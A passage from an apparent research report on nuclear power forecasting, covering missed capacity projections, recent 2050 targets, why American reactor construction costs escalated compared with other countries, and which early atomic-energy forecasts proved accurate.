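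No major region came close to its projection. Western Europe, including France with its large nuclear programme, ended the century with about 125 GW of nuclear capacity instead of 270 to 400. Japan had 43 GW, while the projection for Japan, Australia and New Zealand together was 100 to 150. The former Soviet bloc fell furthest short, with about 45 GW instead of 250 to 450, partly because of the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and the economic collapse after 1989. American regulation cannot explain such large shortfalls in so many countries. *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad*, another chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report, lists slow growth in demand, public opposition, and cost and time overruns among the problems the American industry shared with foreign ones.

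### The targets for 2050

Governments have recently set ambitious nuclear goals again. An executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 makes it American policy to help nuclear capacity expand from about 100 GW in 2024 to 400 GW by 2050 (Federal Register, 2025). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says this is double the Biden administration's target (*New nuclear executive orders*), but that target was for 200 GW of additional capacity, or about 300 GW in all.

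A target differs from a forecast, since a government may set it high on purpose, but it can still be compared with past construction. To reach 400 GW, the United States would have to add an average of 12.5 GW a year from 2027 through 2050. In its best year so far, 1985, it added 9.7 GW. From 1970 to 1990, when American companies built nearly all of the present fleet, capacity grew by 93 GW. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) states that only two reactors have both begun construction and entered commercial operation since 1978.

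Most of the progress in 2026 has been in finance, permits and plans. By late October the government had identified 4.7 GW of extra capacity towards a goal of 5 GW by 2029, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Commitment* (2026). This capacity is to come from raising the output of existing reactors and restarting closed ones. Constellation Energy, for example, plans to add nearly 1.1 GW at existing plants with a federal loan of up to $5 billion. The department also aims to have ten large new reactors under construction by 2030.

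In June the department made a conditional commitment to lend $17.5 billion for those reactors, to pay for components that take years to manufacture (World Nuclear News, *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain*, 2026). On 1 October the Department of Commerce outlined a $120 billion agreement with South Korea to build eight large reactors in the United States, which do not yet have sites (World Nuclear News, *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units*, 2026). Later that month a developer proposed a plant in Kentucky with up to six AP1000s, Westinghouse reactors of about 1.1 GW each (Patel, *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky*, 2026).

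Smaller designs are also progressing. The Department of Energy's *Learn more about Unleashing Commercial Nuclear Power in the United States* reports that a fourth experimental reactor in a federal pilot programme achieved a chain reaction in July, though at zero power, which tests the core without producing useful heat. In November, Young (2026) reported in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* that a permit for the reactor developer X-energy had raised hopes of a revival, but costs remained high and some projects were still in trouble.

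If the government reaches its goal of 5 GW and all ten large reactors are eventually finished, the country will gain about 16 GW, or roughly a twentieth of the 300 GW it wants. There is no list for the remaining 284 GW like the 58 GW list that utilities had drawn up by 1967, and even that list was a good guide only for the next thirteen years.

International projections have been rising too. In 2020 the IAEA projected world capacity of 363 to 715 GW in 2050 (Nuclear News, *IAEA*, 2020). The following year it raised its projections for the first time since the 2011 Fukushima accident, and it has kept raising them. The high case reached 873 GW in 2022 (ANS Nuclear Cafe, *IAEA projects increase in nuclear's growth for second year in a row*, 2022) and 992 GW in the 2025 edition (World Nuclear News, *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*). The high case thus grew by 277 GW in five years,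 while operating capacity stayed between about 370 and 390 GW.

This resembles the AEC's upward revisions of the 1960s, with the important improvement that the IAEA also publishes a low case. Its 2024 low case was 514 GW, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA raises nuclear growth projections, with SMRs taking growing share*. At the end of that year, 377 GW of capacity was operating and 64 GW was under construction. Those reactors would total about 440 GW if none closed, so even the low case depends on plants that nobody had started to build.

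The industry is more optimistic. The World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026) reports that reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025 and that capacity could reach 1,457 GW by 2050. Reaching that from 377 GW would take net additions of more than 40 GW a year, which is more than the world has ever started up in a single year and almost exactly the pace that Krymm and Charpentier's lower projection required after 1978.

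## Why did nuclear power plants become so expensive?

American utilities ordered most of their reactors using estimates of about half the eventual cost or less. Those estimates were based on the prices of a few early plants that manufacturers had sold at a loss. By the late 1970s, a new plant cost several times as much as the first ones, even after adjusting for inflation. Stricter safety rules explain a large part of the rise, but costs also rose in countries with different regulators, and some American plants avoided the largest increases.

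### The fixed-price plants

In a turnkey contract, the manufacturer designs, builds and licenses a complete power station for a fixed price. Oyster Creek, whose 1963 order made nuclear power look competitive, was one of 13 plants sold this way between December 1962 and mid-1966. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) gives Oyster Creek's price as $132 per kilowatt of capacity. Two subsidised plants ordered about a year earlier had cost their buyers around $180 per kilowatt, and coal-fired stations cost $110 to $160.

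The manufacturers lost heavily on the 13 plants. In 1974 the AEC estimated that the plants had cost $2.33 billion to build, while the utilities reported paying $1.25 billion. By these figures, General Electric lost about $610 million and Westinghouse about $470 million. Montgomery and Quirk call such numbers educated guesses, but company executives also indicated combined losses of around a billion dollars.

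General Electric reportedly expected to lose money on Oyster Creek and hoped to break even once it had built three such plants. Montgomery and Quirk doubt that either General Electric or Westinghouse foresaw the scale of the losses. Westinghouse blamed labour costs, which rose by about 5 per cent a year before 1967 and by 30 per cent a year afterwards. By that time both companies had stopped offering fixed prices.

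In 1966, when quoted prices were at their lowest, TVA estimated that nuclear electricity would cost 17 per cent less than electricity from coal. It expected to pay $116 per kilowatt for the nuclear plant and $117 for a coal-fired one, so nuclear's advantage came almost entirely from cheaper fuel. A year later, according to Resources, TVA's estimate of the total cost of nuclear power had risen by 15 per cent. With the advantage gone, TVA ordered one plant of each kind.

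Utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, only seven of them on turnkey terms, and would bear any increase in the cost of the rest. Montgomery and Quirk compared the first cost estimates for each year's orders with the cost of the plants finished by January 1977. For turnkey plants, they added the makers' estimated losses to the price.

| Year of order | First estimate, per kilowatt | Actual cost, per kilowatt | Actual divided by estimate |
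|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $120 | $240 | 2.0 |
| 1966 | $125 | $240 | 1.9 |
| 1967 | $150 | $365 | 2.4 |
| 1968 | $155 | $460 | 3.0 |

The last two rows understate the overrun, because the slowest and most expensive plants of those years were still under construction.

### How far costs rose

Inflation accounts for some of these overruns, so analysts usually compare overnight costs, which exclude interest, in constant dollars. Most long histories rely on *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which compiled overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) uses the same data, as does *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), which Brian Potter wrote for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The American record in 2010 dollars is shown below.

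| Plants | Overnight cost per kilowatt | Time to build |
|---|---|---|
| Begun in the late 1960s | $1,000 or less | 3–5 years for plants finished in the 1960s |
| Begun 1967–72, finished before March 1979 | From $600–900, rising to $1,800–2,500 | About 6 years for a typical permit of 1967 |
| Begun in the 1970s, finished after March 1979 | Up to nearly $11,000 | Mostly 10–15 years, a few over 20 |
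| Begun in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s | None | None |
| Begun in 2013 (Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia) | $7,730 | About 10 years |

Reactor costs had been climbing steeply for years before March 1979, when a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *AHC*, an online discussion of the accident, quotes a cost increase of 187 per cent, or 23 per cent a year, for the 48 reactors in the second row. Pielke reports that plants under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and a median construction time 2.2 times as long.

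The earliest plants cost more to build than their buyers paid. If the AEC's estimate of the manufacturers' losses is right, the turnkey plants cost almost twice their price, and any history that starts from that price exaggerates the later rise in costs by the same factor.

Costs normally fall as an industry gains experience. Engineers describe this with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative capacity doubles. If the cost C depends on cumulative capacity x as

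C = a × x^(−b)

then the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). One set of international guidelines for new reactors assumes 6 per cent. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, calculated a rate of minus 115 per cent from 107 American plants, which means that each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost by 2.15. They also checked whether the mixture of designs was hiding some learning. It was not: costs rose within each of the four most common designs, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest.

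### Changing safety rules

The AEC, and after 1975 the NRC, published guides to the design and construction practices they would accept. IFP quotes the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, who counted 21 of these guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. Builders had to strengthen structures against earthquakes, brace pipes, and separate back-up equipment so that one fire could not disable all of it.

Many of the changes applied to plants already under construction. Crews removed finished work and waited for new drawings, and contractors refused to quote fixed prices because nobody knew what they would end up building. At Diablo Canyon in California, moving a component that got in the way of another required a drawing, an engineer's evaluation and a formal release. Each of the thousands of changes took days or weeks. Quality control also accounted for 41 per cent of the cost of a nuclear plant's structural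 steel and 23 per cent of the cost of its concrete, according to one estimate that IFP cites.

IFP also cites a 1980 study's estimate that regulation raised the cost of a plant by 176 per cent between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. Engineers make such estimates by pricing a plant built to the rules of different years. This isolates the effect of new requirements, but it depends on the engineers' judgement of which changes the rules forced. Estimates from the time differ widely. The Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented the industry, said the changes of the 1970s had roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity. Engineers at Oak Ridge thought quantities of material had generally grown by 25 to 50 per cent.

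In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, which Crawford (2021) summarised for the blog *The Roots of Progress*, the reactor designer Jack Devanney blames the principle that plants must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). He argues that American regulators treat any cost as reasonable while nuclear power stays within its competitors' price range. If a better design saves money, the regulator can demand that the owner spend the saving on more safety, so nuclear power could never become cheaper than its rivals.

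This argument may describe a real pressure on regulators, but it cannot explain most of the rise. IFP points out that every country and the US Navy have adopted ALARA, yet their costs differ enormously. The argument also implies that costs should stop rising once nuclear power is as expensive as its rivals, but some utilities were already switching from nuclear to coal in 1972 because nuclear plants had become too expensive. Most of the additions Komanoff described protect against accidents, whereas ALARA mainly concerns the small doses people receive in normal operation.

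Many of the new rules corrected real mistakes. According to IFP, nobody had considered earthquakes in designing an American nuclear plant until a utility proposed one at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault. Regulators had similarly overlooked tornadoes. The extra steel needed to withstand earthquakes was always part of the cost of a safe plant, and the early estimates were wrong to omit it. Other spending was wasted, as when workers installed steel, tore it out and installed it again. Cost studies generally count both as the effect of regulation, so a large regulatory share does not mean that better regulators could have avoided all of it.

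### Licensing and the Calvert Cliffs ruling

A utility needed a construction permit before it could build a plant and an operating licence before it could run it. Construction permits took an average of 10.5 months for applications filed in 1966 and 37.7 months for those filed in 1970. In the 1970s Irvin Bupp, a Harvard researcher, compared plants statistically and found that those that took longer to license had higher total costs, while construction time made no significant difference. He concluded that opponents, who intervened in the licensing hearings, had used the process to drive costs up.

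Montgomery and Quirk tested this by comparing contested and uncontested applications. The time to get a permit rose from 13.8 to 40.8 months for contested applications and from 8.7 to 28.3 months for uncontested ones, so about 70 per cent of the extra delay would have occurred even if nobody had objected. The estimate is rough, since only three of the twelve applications from 1970 went uncontested, and the AEC's staff worked more slowly when they expected a challenge. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* traces much of the backlog to the variety of designs that competing manufacturers kept submitting for review.

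Opponents had their greatest success in court. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC applied it narrowly, and opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, sued. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to consider all the environmental effects of a plant before licensing it. The agency then had to prepare new environmental statements for every plant not yet in operation. The trade magazine *Electrical World* estimated that construction had been delayed at 48 plants by October 1972.

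The backlog did not last. Davis (2019), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, reports that by 1974 the AEC had cut the time for a construction permit to 19 months and was issuing operating licences as plants became ready for fuel. Yet the cost of newly finished plants rose by about 30 per cent in 1975 and again in 1976. Earlier delays caused some of that increase, but slow permitting cannot explain why costs kept rising for years after permitting sped up.

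The ruling and the safety reviews of the same period also changed what utilities had to build. Redesigned water intakes, quieter machinery and similar measures added about $12 million to the cost of a plant, and new emergency cooling requirements added about $4 million. The AEC estimated that all the environmental and safety changes of 1971 to 1973 together added $90 per kilowatt. That is about 15 per cent of the $583 per kilowatt that utilities in early 1975 expected to pay for plants they had ordered in 1973. This was a substantial increase for two years of new rules, but far too small to explain why costs had doubled or tripled.

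### Building bigger before the first plants had run

Utilities had no experience with large reactors when they first ordered them, but expected them to cost less per kilowatt, as large coal-fired stations had. But larger reactors are harder to keep safe, because fission products keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops. This heat starts at about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, or around 200 megawatts in a 1,000-megawatt plant, whose reactor produces some 3,000 megawatts of heat. If the cooling fails, the core can melt and threaten the building around it, so regulators demanded more elaborate emergency cooling.

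Some of the new rules therefore resulted from building bigger plants, so the two explanations overlap. Walker (1992) writes in *Containing the Atom*, an official history of nuclear regulation, that the boom in orders had an enormous effect on how the AEC regulated.

The boom also overwhelmed suppliers. A 1970 survey found that labour trouble had delayed 28 plants, licensing 25, late pressure vessels (the steel tanks that hold the reactor core) 21, and public opposition 16. Montgomery and Quirk conclude that such bottlenecks caused most of the cost increase before 1970, and that changes opponents won in the licensing process, including stricter safety standards, were the main cause afterwards. Bottlenecks should clear as suppliers expand, and new firms were making the large components by 1974, so the persistent rise in cost needs another explanation.

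### Lost hours on the building site

Eash-Gates and colleagues looked for that explanation in the costs of a single design, the Westinghouse four-loop plant, between 1976 and 1987. They used government engineers' regular estimates, which divided the plant's cost under 61 headings, and calculated each heading's share of the total increase. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase, much more than concrete, steel and machinery.

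Work also slowed down. In American construction as a whole, the amount of material workers installed per hour fell by about 14 per cent, and on nuclear sites it fell five to six times as fast. IFP reports a 1980 study in which nuclear construction workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for tools and materials, 8 hours to overcrowding and clashes with other crews, and nearly 6 hours redoing work.

Poor management and changing rules could each produce these losses. To separate them, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30 per cent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction. IFP cites this as evidence that regulation caused at least 30 per cent of the increase for whole plants between 1976 and 1988, but the study does not support that, because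 the containment building's direct cost is only 3 or 4 per cent of a plant's. Regulation may also account for more than 30 per cent of the building's cost increase, since safety rules influenced its design and, less directly, the morale and organisation of the workforce.

Vogtle 3 and 4, the newest American reactors, had similar trouble under a reformed system. The NRC now approves a complete design before construction starts, which was meant to stop changes halfway through. But Vogtle's AP1000 design was hard to build because its components were packed too closely together, and every departure from the approved drawings needed further approval. Workers took at least eight times as long to place concrete as industry guidelines assume. The two reactors cost about $35 billion. China's first AP1000, at Sanmen, also took more than nine years to build, so American licensing was not the only reason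 for the delays.

### Interest and delay

Overnight cost leaves out interest, although no utility can avoid paying it. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over T years and borrows at an annual rate r, each dollar of construction has grown by opening day to

(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

dollars. The best corporate borrowers paid about 5.5 per cent in 1967, 8.4 per cent in 1976 and 12 per cent in 1980.

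| Years of construction | Interest rate | Final cost of each dollar spent | Interest as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5% | $1.15 | 13% |
| 5 | 12% | $1.37 | 27% |
| 12 | 5.5% | $1.42 | 29% |
| 12 | 12% | $2.24 | 55% |

Long construction or high interest alone adds about a fifth to the cost of a plant, but together they nearly double it. Actual plants fell within this range. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, report that interest made up an average of 46 per cent of the cost of American reactors. Part of the high interest rates of the period only compensated lenders for inflation, so the real cost was somewhat lower than the table suggests.

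Utilities chose some of the delay themselves. As demand slowed and money ran short in 1974, they postponed more than a third of the reactors under construction, typically by two years. Interest during construction helps explain why finished plants were ruinous for their owners, but not why overnight cost rose, because overnight cost excludes interest.

### What happened in other countries

Most countries with nuclear power use reactors much like American ones, but their regulators, courts and builders differ. The table gives overnight costs per kilowatt from Pielke's comparison, except for the Chinese figures. Those come from a separate study by Liu and colleagues (2025), so only their trend is safe to compare with the others.

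| Country | Earlier plants | Later plants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $1,000 or less (begun in the late 1960s) | Up to nearly $11,000 (finished after March 1979) |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (begun in the 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | $3,500 (begun 1972) | $1,690 (begun 1997), then $1,762–2,061 (begun 2008–13) |
| China | $5,180 (begun 1987) | About $1,300 (the latest plants of the Chinese Hualong One design) |

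Lovering and colleagues concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology. Ted Nordhaus, a coauthor, went further in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, describing dramatic cost escalation as an American phenomenon that followed the Three Mile Island accident. The costs of the 48 American reactors finished before the accident are evidence that the escalation began earlier.

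Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) sharply criticised that paper in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. They objected that overnight costs leave out the cost of delays, and argued that the early demonstration plants, which make costs appear to fall at first, were too small and unusual to be a good guide to modern reactors. They noted that costs in the paper's own graphs almost always rise from the 1970s onwards, except in South Korea. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, also found that costs in seven countries stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. A change in so many countries suggests a shared cause, such as larger reactors or new knowledge about accidents, in addition to causes specific to the United States.

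France is the most disputed case. The state utility built its 900-megawatt reactors in long series, usually taking five and a half to seven and a half years for each, and its chief executive told engineers with good ideas that "right now, we change nothing". Pielke describes the cost increases within that series as modest, with larger jumps when the utility moved to new designs. Arnulf Grubler was gloomier, calling the programme "a case of negative learning by doing" in the title of a 2010 study. He argued that each generation of reactors was larger and more complicated than the last, and that costs rose with the complexity.

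Part of the disagreement is about accounting. Lovering and colleagues used the French national auditor's figure of €73 billion for construction. Koomey and colleagues say the auditor left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs, and that interest brings the total to €106 billion. Even in Grubler's account, France did much better than the United States. It built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000, on average 2.6 years faster than American utilities and at much lower cost.

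In South Korea, where a single state-owned company repeatedly built one standard design, costs fell by half over 25 years. The company also supplied the cost figures. The Breakthrough Institute has since published them, which answers the complaint that nobody could inspect them, but no outsider has audited them. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that the paper reporting the decline gives the number of Korean reactors as anything from 24 to 28, and suspected that it mixed estimates for unfinished plants with real costs. They were probably right. Pielke repeats construction times of 72 to 79 months for the last four reactors, but one of them, Shin-Hanul 1, took about 125 months, from July 2012 to December 2022. The low costs reported for those four are therefore doubtful, but the earlier decline is based on plants that had long been running.

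China has built many more reactors in recent years. Liu and colleagues studied its 58 operating reactors and found that the share of Chinese-made parts predicted cost better than any other factor, because those parts cost about half as much as imports. Independent checks are scarce in China too, and cheap domestic manufacturing is weak evidence of what American rules cost. But the Chinese and Korean records both suggest that costs can fall when one organisation keeps building and its suppliers keep their skills.

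### If the rules had stayed fixed

Inflation and interest account for part of the rise in American costs. Montgomery and Quirk found that the cost of newly finished plants rose by 136 per cent between 1972 and 1976. Ordinary construction inflation and higher interest rates alone would have raised it by about 60 per cent. Dividing 2.36 by 1.6 leaves an increase of about 48 per cent for rules, delays and bottlenecks together.

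Japan gives some idea of what might have happened without American regulation. Japanese overnight costs roughly doubled between the plants of the 1970s and those begun later, even though construction took only about four years on average. American costs rose about ninefold in a decade. If the American industry had faced the same pressures as the Japanese, its costs would have doubled even under fixed rules, and the remaining factor of four or five would be peculiar to the United States. Regulation probably explains some of the doubling too, since Japan also tightened its rules. The American factor reflects the country's many designs, inexperienced utilities and poorly run sites as well as its regulators.

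The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida helps to separate the effect of strict rules on cost from the effect of changing rules. The Breakthrough Institute reports that it took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, less than a third as much as the most expensive plants of its time. It faced the same regulator and the same aftermath of Three Mile Island as those plants, but construction began only in 1977, so its builders could design for many of the new requirements from the start. One plant proves little, but it suggests that strict rules known in advance were compatible with a roughly threefold rise in cost, and that further increases at other plants came from changes during construction and bad management.

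Large projects that no nuclear regulator oversees also run over budget. Gilbert and colleagues report average overruns of 117 per cent for reactors, 71 per cent for hydroelectric dams and 13 per cent for plants such as those fired by coal and gas. Solar plants, which builders assemble from factory-made panels, averaged 1 per cent. Much of the nuclear problem seems common to any huge structure built on site.

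The US Navy has built reactors to repeated designs without public hearings. It used one type of reactor in 98 submarines, and cut the cost of a Virginia-class submarine from about $2.8 billion to less than $2 billion. But a 1961 Navy study put the cost of a nuclear surface ship at about one and a half times that of an oil-fired one. Navies pay for endurance, so these costs are little guide to the price of electricity, but they are no reason to expect that stable rules would make reactors cheap.

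Changing rules were probably the largest single cause of the American rise in overnight cost during the 1970s, both directly and through the disorder they created on building sites. Their exact share is unclear because rules changed, reactors grew and management worsened at the same time. Slower growth in demand did more than the rules to keep capacity below the AEC's forecasts. Davis reports that by the end of September 1974 utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, chiefly because demand had slowed and they could not raise money. According to Koomey and colleagues, 40 per cent of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island. Cheaper plants would have kept some of those orders but would not have made up for the slower growth in demand.

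### Plants that the public refused

Public opposition stopped plants directly and also raised costs by influencing regulation. The NRC once proposed to exempt materials with very low radioactivity from its controls, but according to IFP, protests from the public and Congress forced it to suspend the plan. It is less clear how much opponents shaped the rules of the 1970s. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) leaves open whether activists deliberately made nuclear power expensive or regulators just had no incentive to keep it affordable.

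Public rejection of nuclear power is easiest to identify where a plant had already been built, because construction cost could no longer be the reason for rejecting it. Austria finished a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, then voted against starting it in November 1978, by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and the country had closed its four plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94 per cent of voters rejected them in a 2011 referendum, three months after the Fukushima accident.

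Germany's case is similar, though its government made the decision. Regulation had already raised costs enough that no new reactor started construction after 1982. After Fukushima, Angela Merkel's government decided to close the working reactors too, and the last ones shut in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing the first half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was $0.2 billion a year, so saving money could not have been the reason to close them.

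In the United States, outright refusals mattered less. Local protests helped stop the Bodega Bay plant in the 1960s, although a nearby earthquake fault gave opponents a strong technical case. On Long Island, the Shoreham plant cost around $6 billion and never entered commercial service because local officials refused to take part in its evacuation plan. But such cases were a small share of the more than 100 reactors that American utilities cancelled.

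Governments can also reverse a political decision against nuclear power more easily than they can lower its cost. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed its law phasing out nuclear power, two days before Taiwan shut its last reactor.

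## Which forecasts of the period were right?

In 1945 *Newsweek* described some possible uses of atomic energy. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) lists them: atomic aircraft, rockets and cars, large power stations, small power plants for single homes, and tiny generators wired into clothing to keep the wearer warm. Only the large power stations became an industry. Collections of failed predictions often include the cars but rarely the power stations, because people soon stop thinking of a prediction that came true as a prediction.

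### What a list of famous failures leaves out

To calculate a base rate, a forecaster has to count successes as well as failures. Suppose experts made 100 forecasts and 30 came true. If later writers retell half of the 70 failures but only one in ten of the successes, readers will see 35 failures and 3 successes and conclude that 8 per cent of such forecasts come true, when the real figure is 30 per cent. Collecting more famous failures does not correct the estimate, because writers selected those examples in the same way.

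People also forget the pessimists who were wrong. In August 1945, a *New York Herald Tribune* editorial ruled out atomic propulsion for a century, but the nuclear submarine *Nautilus* put to sea within ten years. A professor in Wellington guessed in 1949 that industrial use was five to ten years away and would be limited to large power installations. He was right on both counts. Britain's Calder Hall power station opened in 1956, according to the Open University, and Shippingport followed in 1957.

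The result also depends on how literally one reads a forecast. Woodbury expected small atomic stations in remote regions by 1960, and the US Army started a reactor under the Greenland ice at Camp Century that October. His forecast was right as worded, but the Army removed the reactor within four years and no industry followed.

Critics of nuclear power have preserved some of the sober forecasts. *The Nuclear Power Deception* (Makhijani and Saleska, 1996) argues for phasing the technology out and tries to show that officials who promised cheap electricity should have known better. It quotes C. G. Suits, a vice-president of General Electric, who said in December 1950, thirteen years before the company began selling nuclear plants at a loss, that "this is expensive power, not cheap power".

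Quotations like this one could be chosen as selectively as examples of failed forecasts, such as atomic cars. But Makhijani and Saleska also report that none of the technical studies they reviewed from the 1940s and 1950s predicted cheap nuclear power in the near future. This is stronger evidence because it covers a whole class of documents.

### Devices that worked and stayed in use

The nuclear submarine was the first great success. A diesel submarine ran on batteries under water and had to draw in air to recharge them, usually within a day or two. A reactor needs no air, and a vessel of several thousand tonnes can carry the radiation shielding. In 1950 the US Navy aimed to have a nuclear submarine ready by January 1955, and the *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power on 17 January 1955. Six countries have since built more than 400 nuclear submarines.

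The Soviet nuclear icebreaker *Lenin* entered service in 1959. An icebreaker needs great power for weeks at a time, far from any fuel depot, and the Soviet state was willing to pay almost any price to keep its Arctic sea route open. In August 1977 the *Arktika* became the first surface ship to reach the North Pole. The Soviet Union and Russia have built about a dozen nuclear icebreakers, and Russia is still building more.

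In June 1961 the United States launched a navigation satellite with a generator that turned the heat of decaying plutonium-238 into 2.7 watts of electricity. These generators have no chain reaction to control. They use thermocouples, pairs of materials that produce a current when one end is hotter than the other. Half the plutonium remains after 88 years. More than two dozen American missions have carried these generators. The two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, ran on them for more than 45 years, mostly at distances where sunlight is too weak for solar panels.

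Radioactive isotopes reached far more people. Oak Ridge made its first shipment, to a hospital, in August 1946. Ten years later, according to Time's *The Nuclear Revolution*, at least 350 American companies used isotopes to look for flaws in welds and castings, and almost every large tobacco company used them to check cigarettes. Cobalt-60 costing $100 did the work of $20,000 worth of radium. Hospitals around the world now use isotopes, mostly from reactors, in about 40 million procedures a year.

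France came closest to the nuclear-powered electricity supply that forecasters had promised. It had little coal, oil or gas of its own, and in 2000 it generated 77 per cent of its electricity in nuclear plants. The AEC's 1962 projection that nuclear power would supply up to two-thirds of US electricity by that year was wrong, but France's example suggests it was technically plausible.

In most of these uses the non-nuclear alternative could hardly do the job, so the nuclear device did not have to be cheap. But a device that worked counts towards the successful forecasts only if somebody predicted it. The Navy's date easily meets that condition, but nobody in 1962 predicted that France would get 77 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power.

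### The Thomas report and the General Advisory Committee

The most influential early cost estimate came from a group under Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto. They wrote it in 1946 for Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. According to Time, the group estimated that a 75-megawatt version of the wartime reactors at Hanford would cost $25 million, and that its electricity would cost 23 per cent more than electricity from coal at $7 a ton.

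The Thomas report was optimistic but did not forecast cheap power. Even so, its estimate that nuclear power would cost 23 per cent more than coal was far too low for the first plants. Shippingport, slightly smaller than the plant in the report, made electricity at about ten times the cost of coal. The report's estimate of $333 per kilowatt compares better with the plants that utilities ordered in 1965, which actually cost about $240 per kilowatt, but those plants were several times as large and drew on two decades of further work. The report described something like a mature technology and priced it as if a utility could order it in 1946.

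The AEC's General Advisory Committee was much more cautious. Its nine members advised the agency on scientific and technical matters (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*). In 1947 they included J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Glenn Seaborg.

*Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972) traces the committee's statement on atomic power through its drafts. The July draft contained the unqualified claim that reactors fuelled with natural uranium would never produce power efficiently. Fermi and his colleague Cyril Smith removed that claim in August, which made the forecast more accurate, since Britain and Canada later built power stations that ran on natural uranium.

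The committee adopted the final text on 23 November 1947. It expected two reactors then under development to produce some power within two or three years, though not economically. It could not see how nuclear fuel could replace "any considerable portion of the present power supply of the world" within twenty years. The committee thus forecast both a capability timeline (when a technology will first be able to do something) and a deployment timeline (when people will use it widely).

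The first nuclear electricity came in December 1951, a year or two late. Widdoes, in *Electric Power from Nuclear Energy*, called the AEC's announcement the first authentic record of such an achievement. In 1967, twenty years after the committee's statement, reactors supplied about one per cent of the world's electricity, or roughly 5 per cent of what the world had used in 1947. The committee was right on either reading, but it had only forecast what would not happen by a certain date, so it would have been right even if nuclear power had never spread.

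Some of its reasons were more accurate than others. It said that nuclear plants would always cost more to build than conventional ones, which was true of nearly every American plant if the manufacturers' losses are included. It also doubted that breeder reactors would be practical soon, and they still supply very little of the world's power.

The committee was too pessimistic about uranium. It thought nuclear power would compete only in regions with expensive fuel unless the price of uranium concentrate fell well below $100 a pound. In the 1960s the price was about $8, because prospectors had found far more ore than expected, yet nuclear plants still struggled to compete. Despite the discoveries, there was a lively debate over whether the supply would last, according to Resources' *Nuclear Reactions*.

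This sober forecast might have calmed the public, but officials disagreed about releasing it. Edward Trapnell, a senior information officer at the AEC, feared a worldwide scramble for uranium and headlines promising atomic power in ten years. General Kenneth Nichols wanted to publish, partly because Europeans who expected little from nuclear power might be more willing to sell their uranium to the United States. In 1948 an AEC report to Congress warned against "unwarranted optimism", but the warning never became as famous as Strauss's remark about electricity "too cheap to meter".

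### How much could cheap fuel change?

*Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* (1950) is a study, led by Marschak and Schurr, of how atomic power would affect the world economy. It was carried out by the Cowles Commission, an economics research group at the University of Chicago. An article on the project, *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), covers aluminium, cement, glass, steel, railways and household heating, among others. The article identifies capital charges, rather than uranium or thorium, as a significant part of the cost of atomic power.

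Free fuel would have cut a household's electricity bill by only about an eighth, and it would have done even less for the price of most manufactured goods. If fuel is a fraction f of the cost of electricity, and electricity is a fraction p of the cost of a product, then free fuel lowers the cost of the product by

f × p

Makhijani and Saleska estimate that the largest industrial customers paid about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 1954, of which 0.4 cents was the cost of coal. If electricity makes up 15 per cent of a product's cost, free fuel would reduce that cost by 6 per cent (0.4 × 0.15). If electricity makes up 2 per cent, as in much of manufacturing, the saving is less than 1 per cent.

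The Cowles economists were right about capital charges, which made up most of the cost of nuclear electricity. They were only partly right that this cost would be stable. Makhijani and Saleska report that in the 1980s fuel, operation and maintenance came to cost more at nuclear plants than at coal-fired ones.

### The panel of 1956

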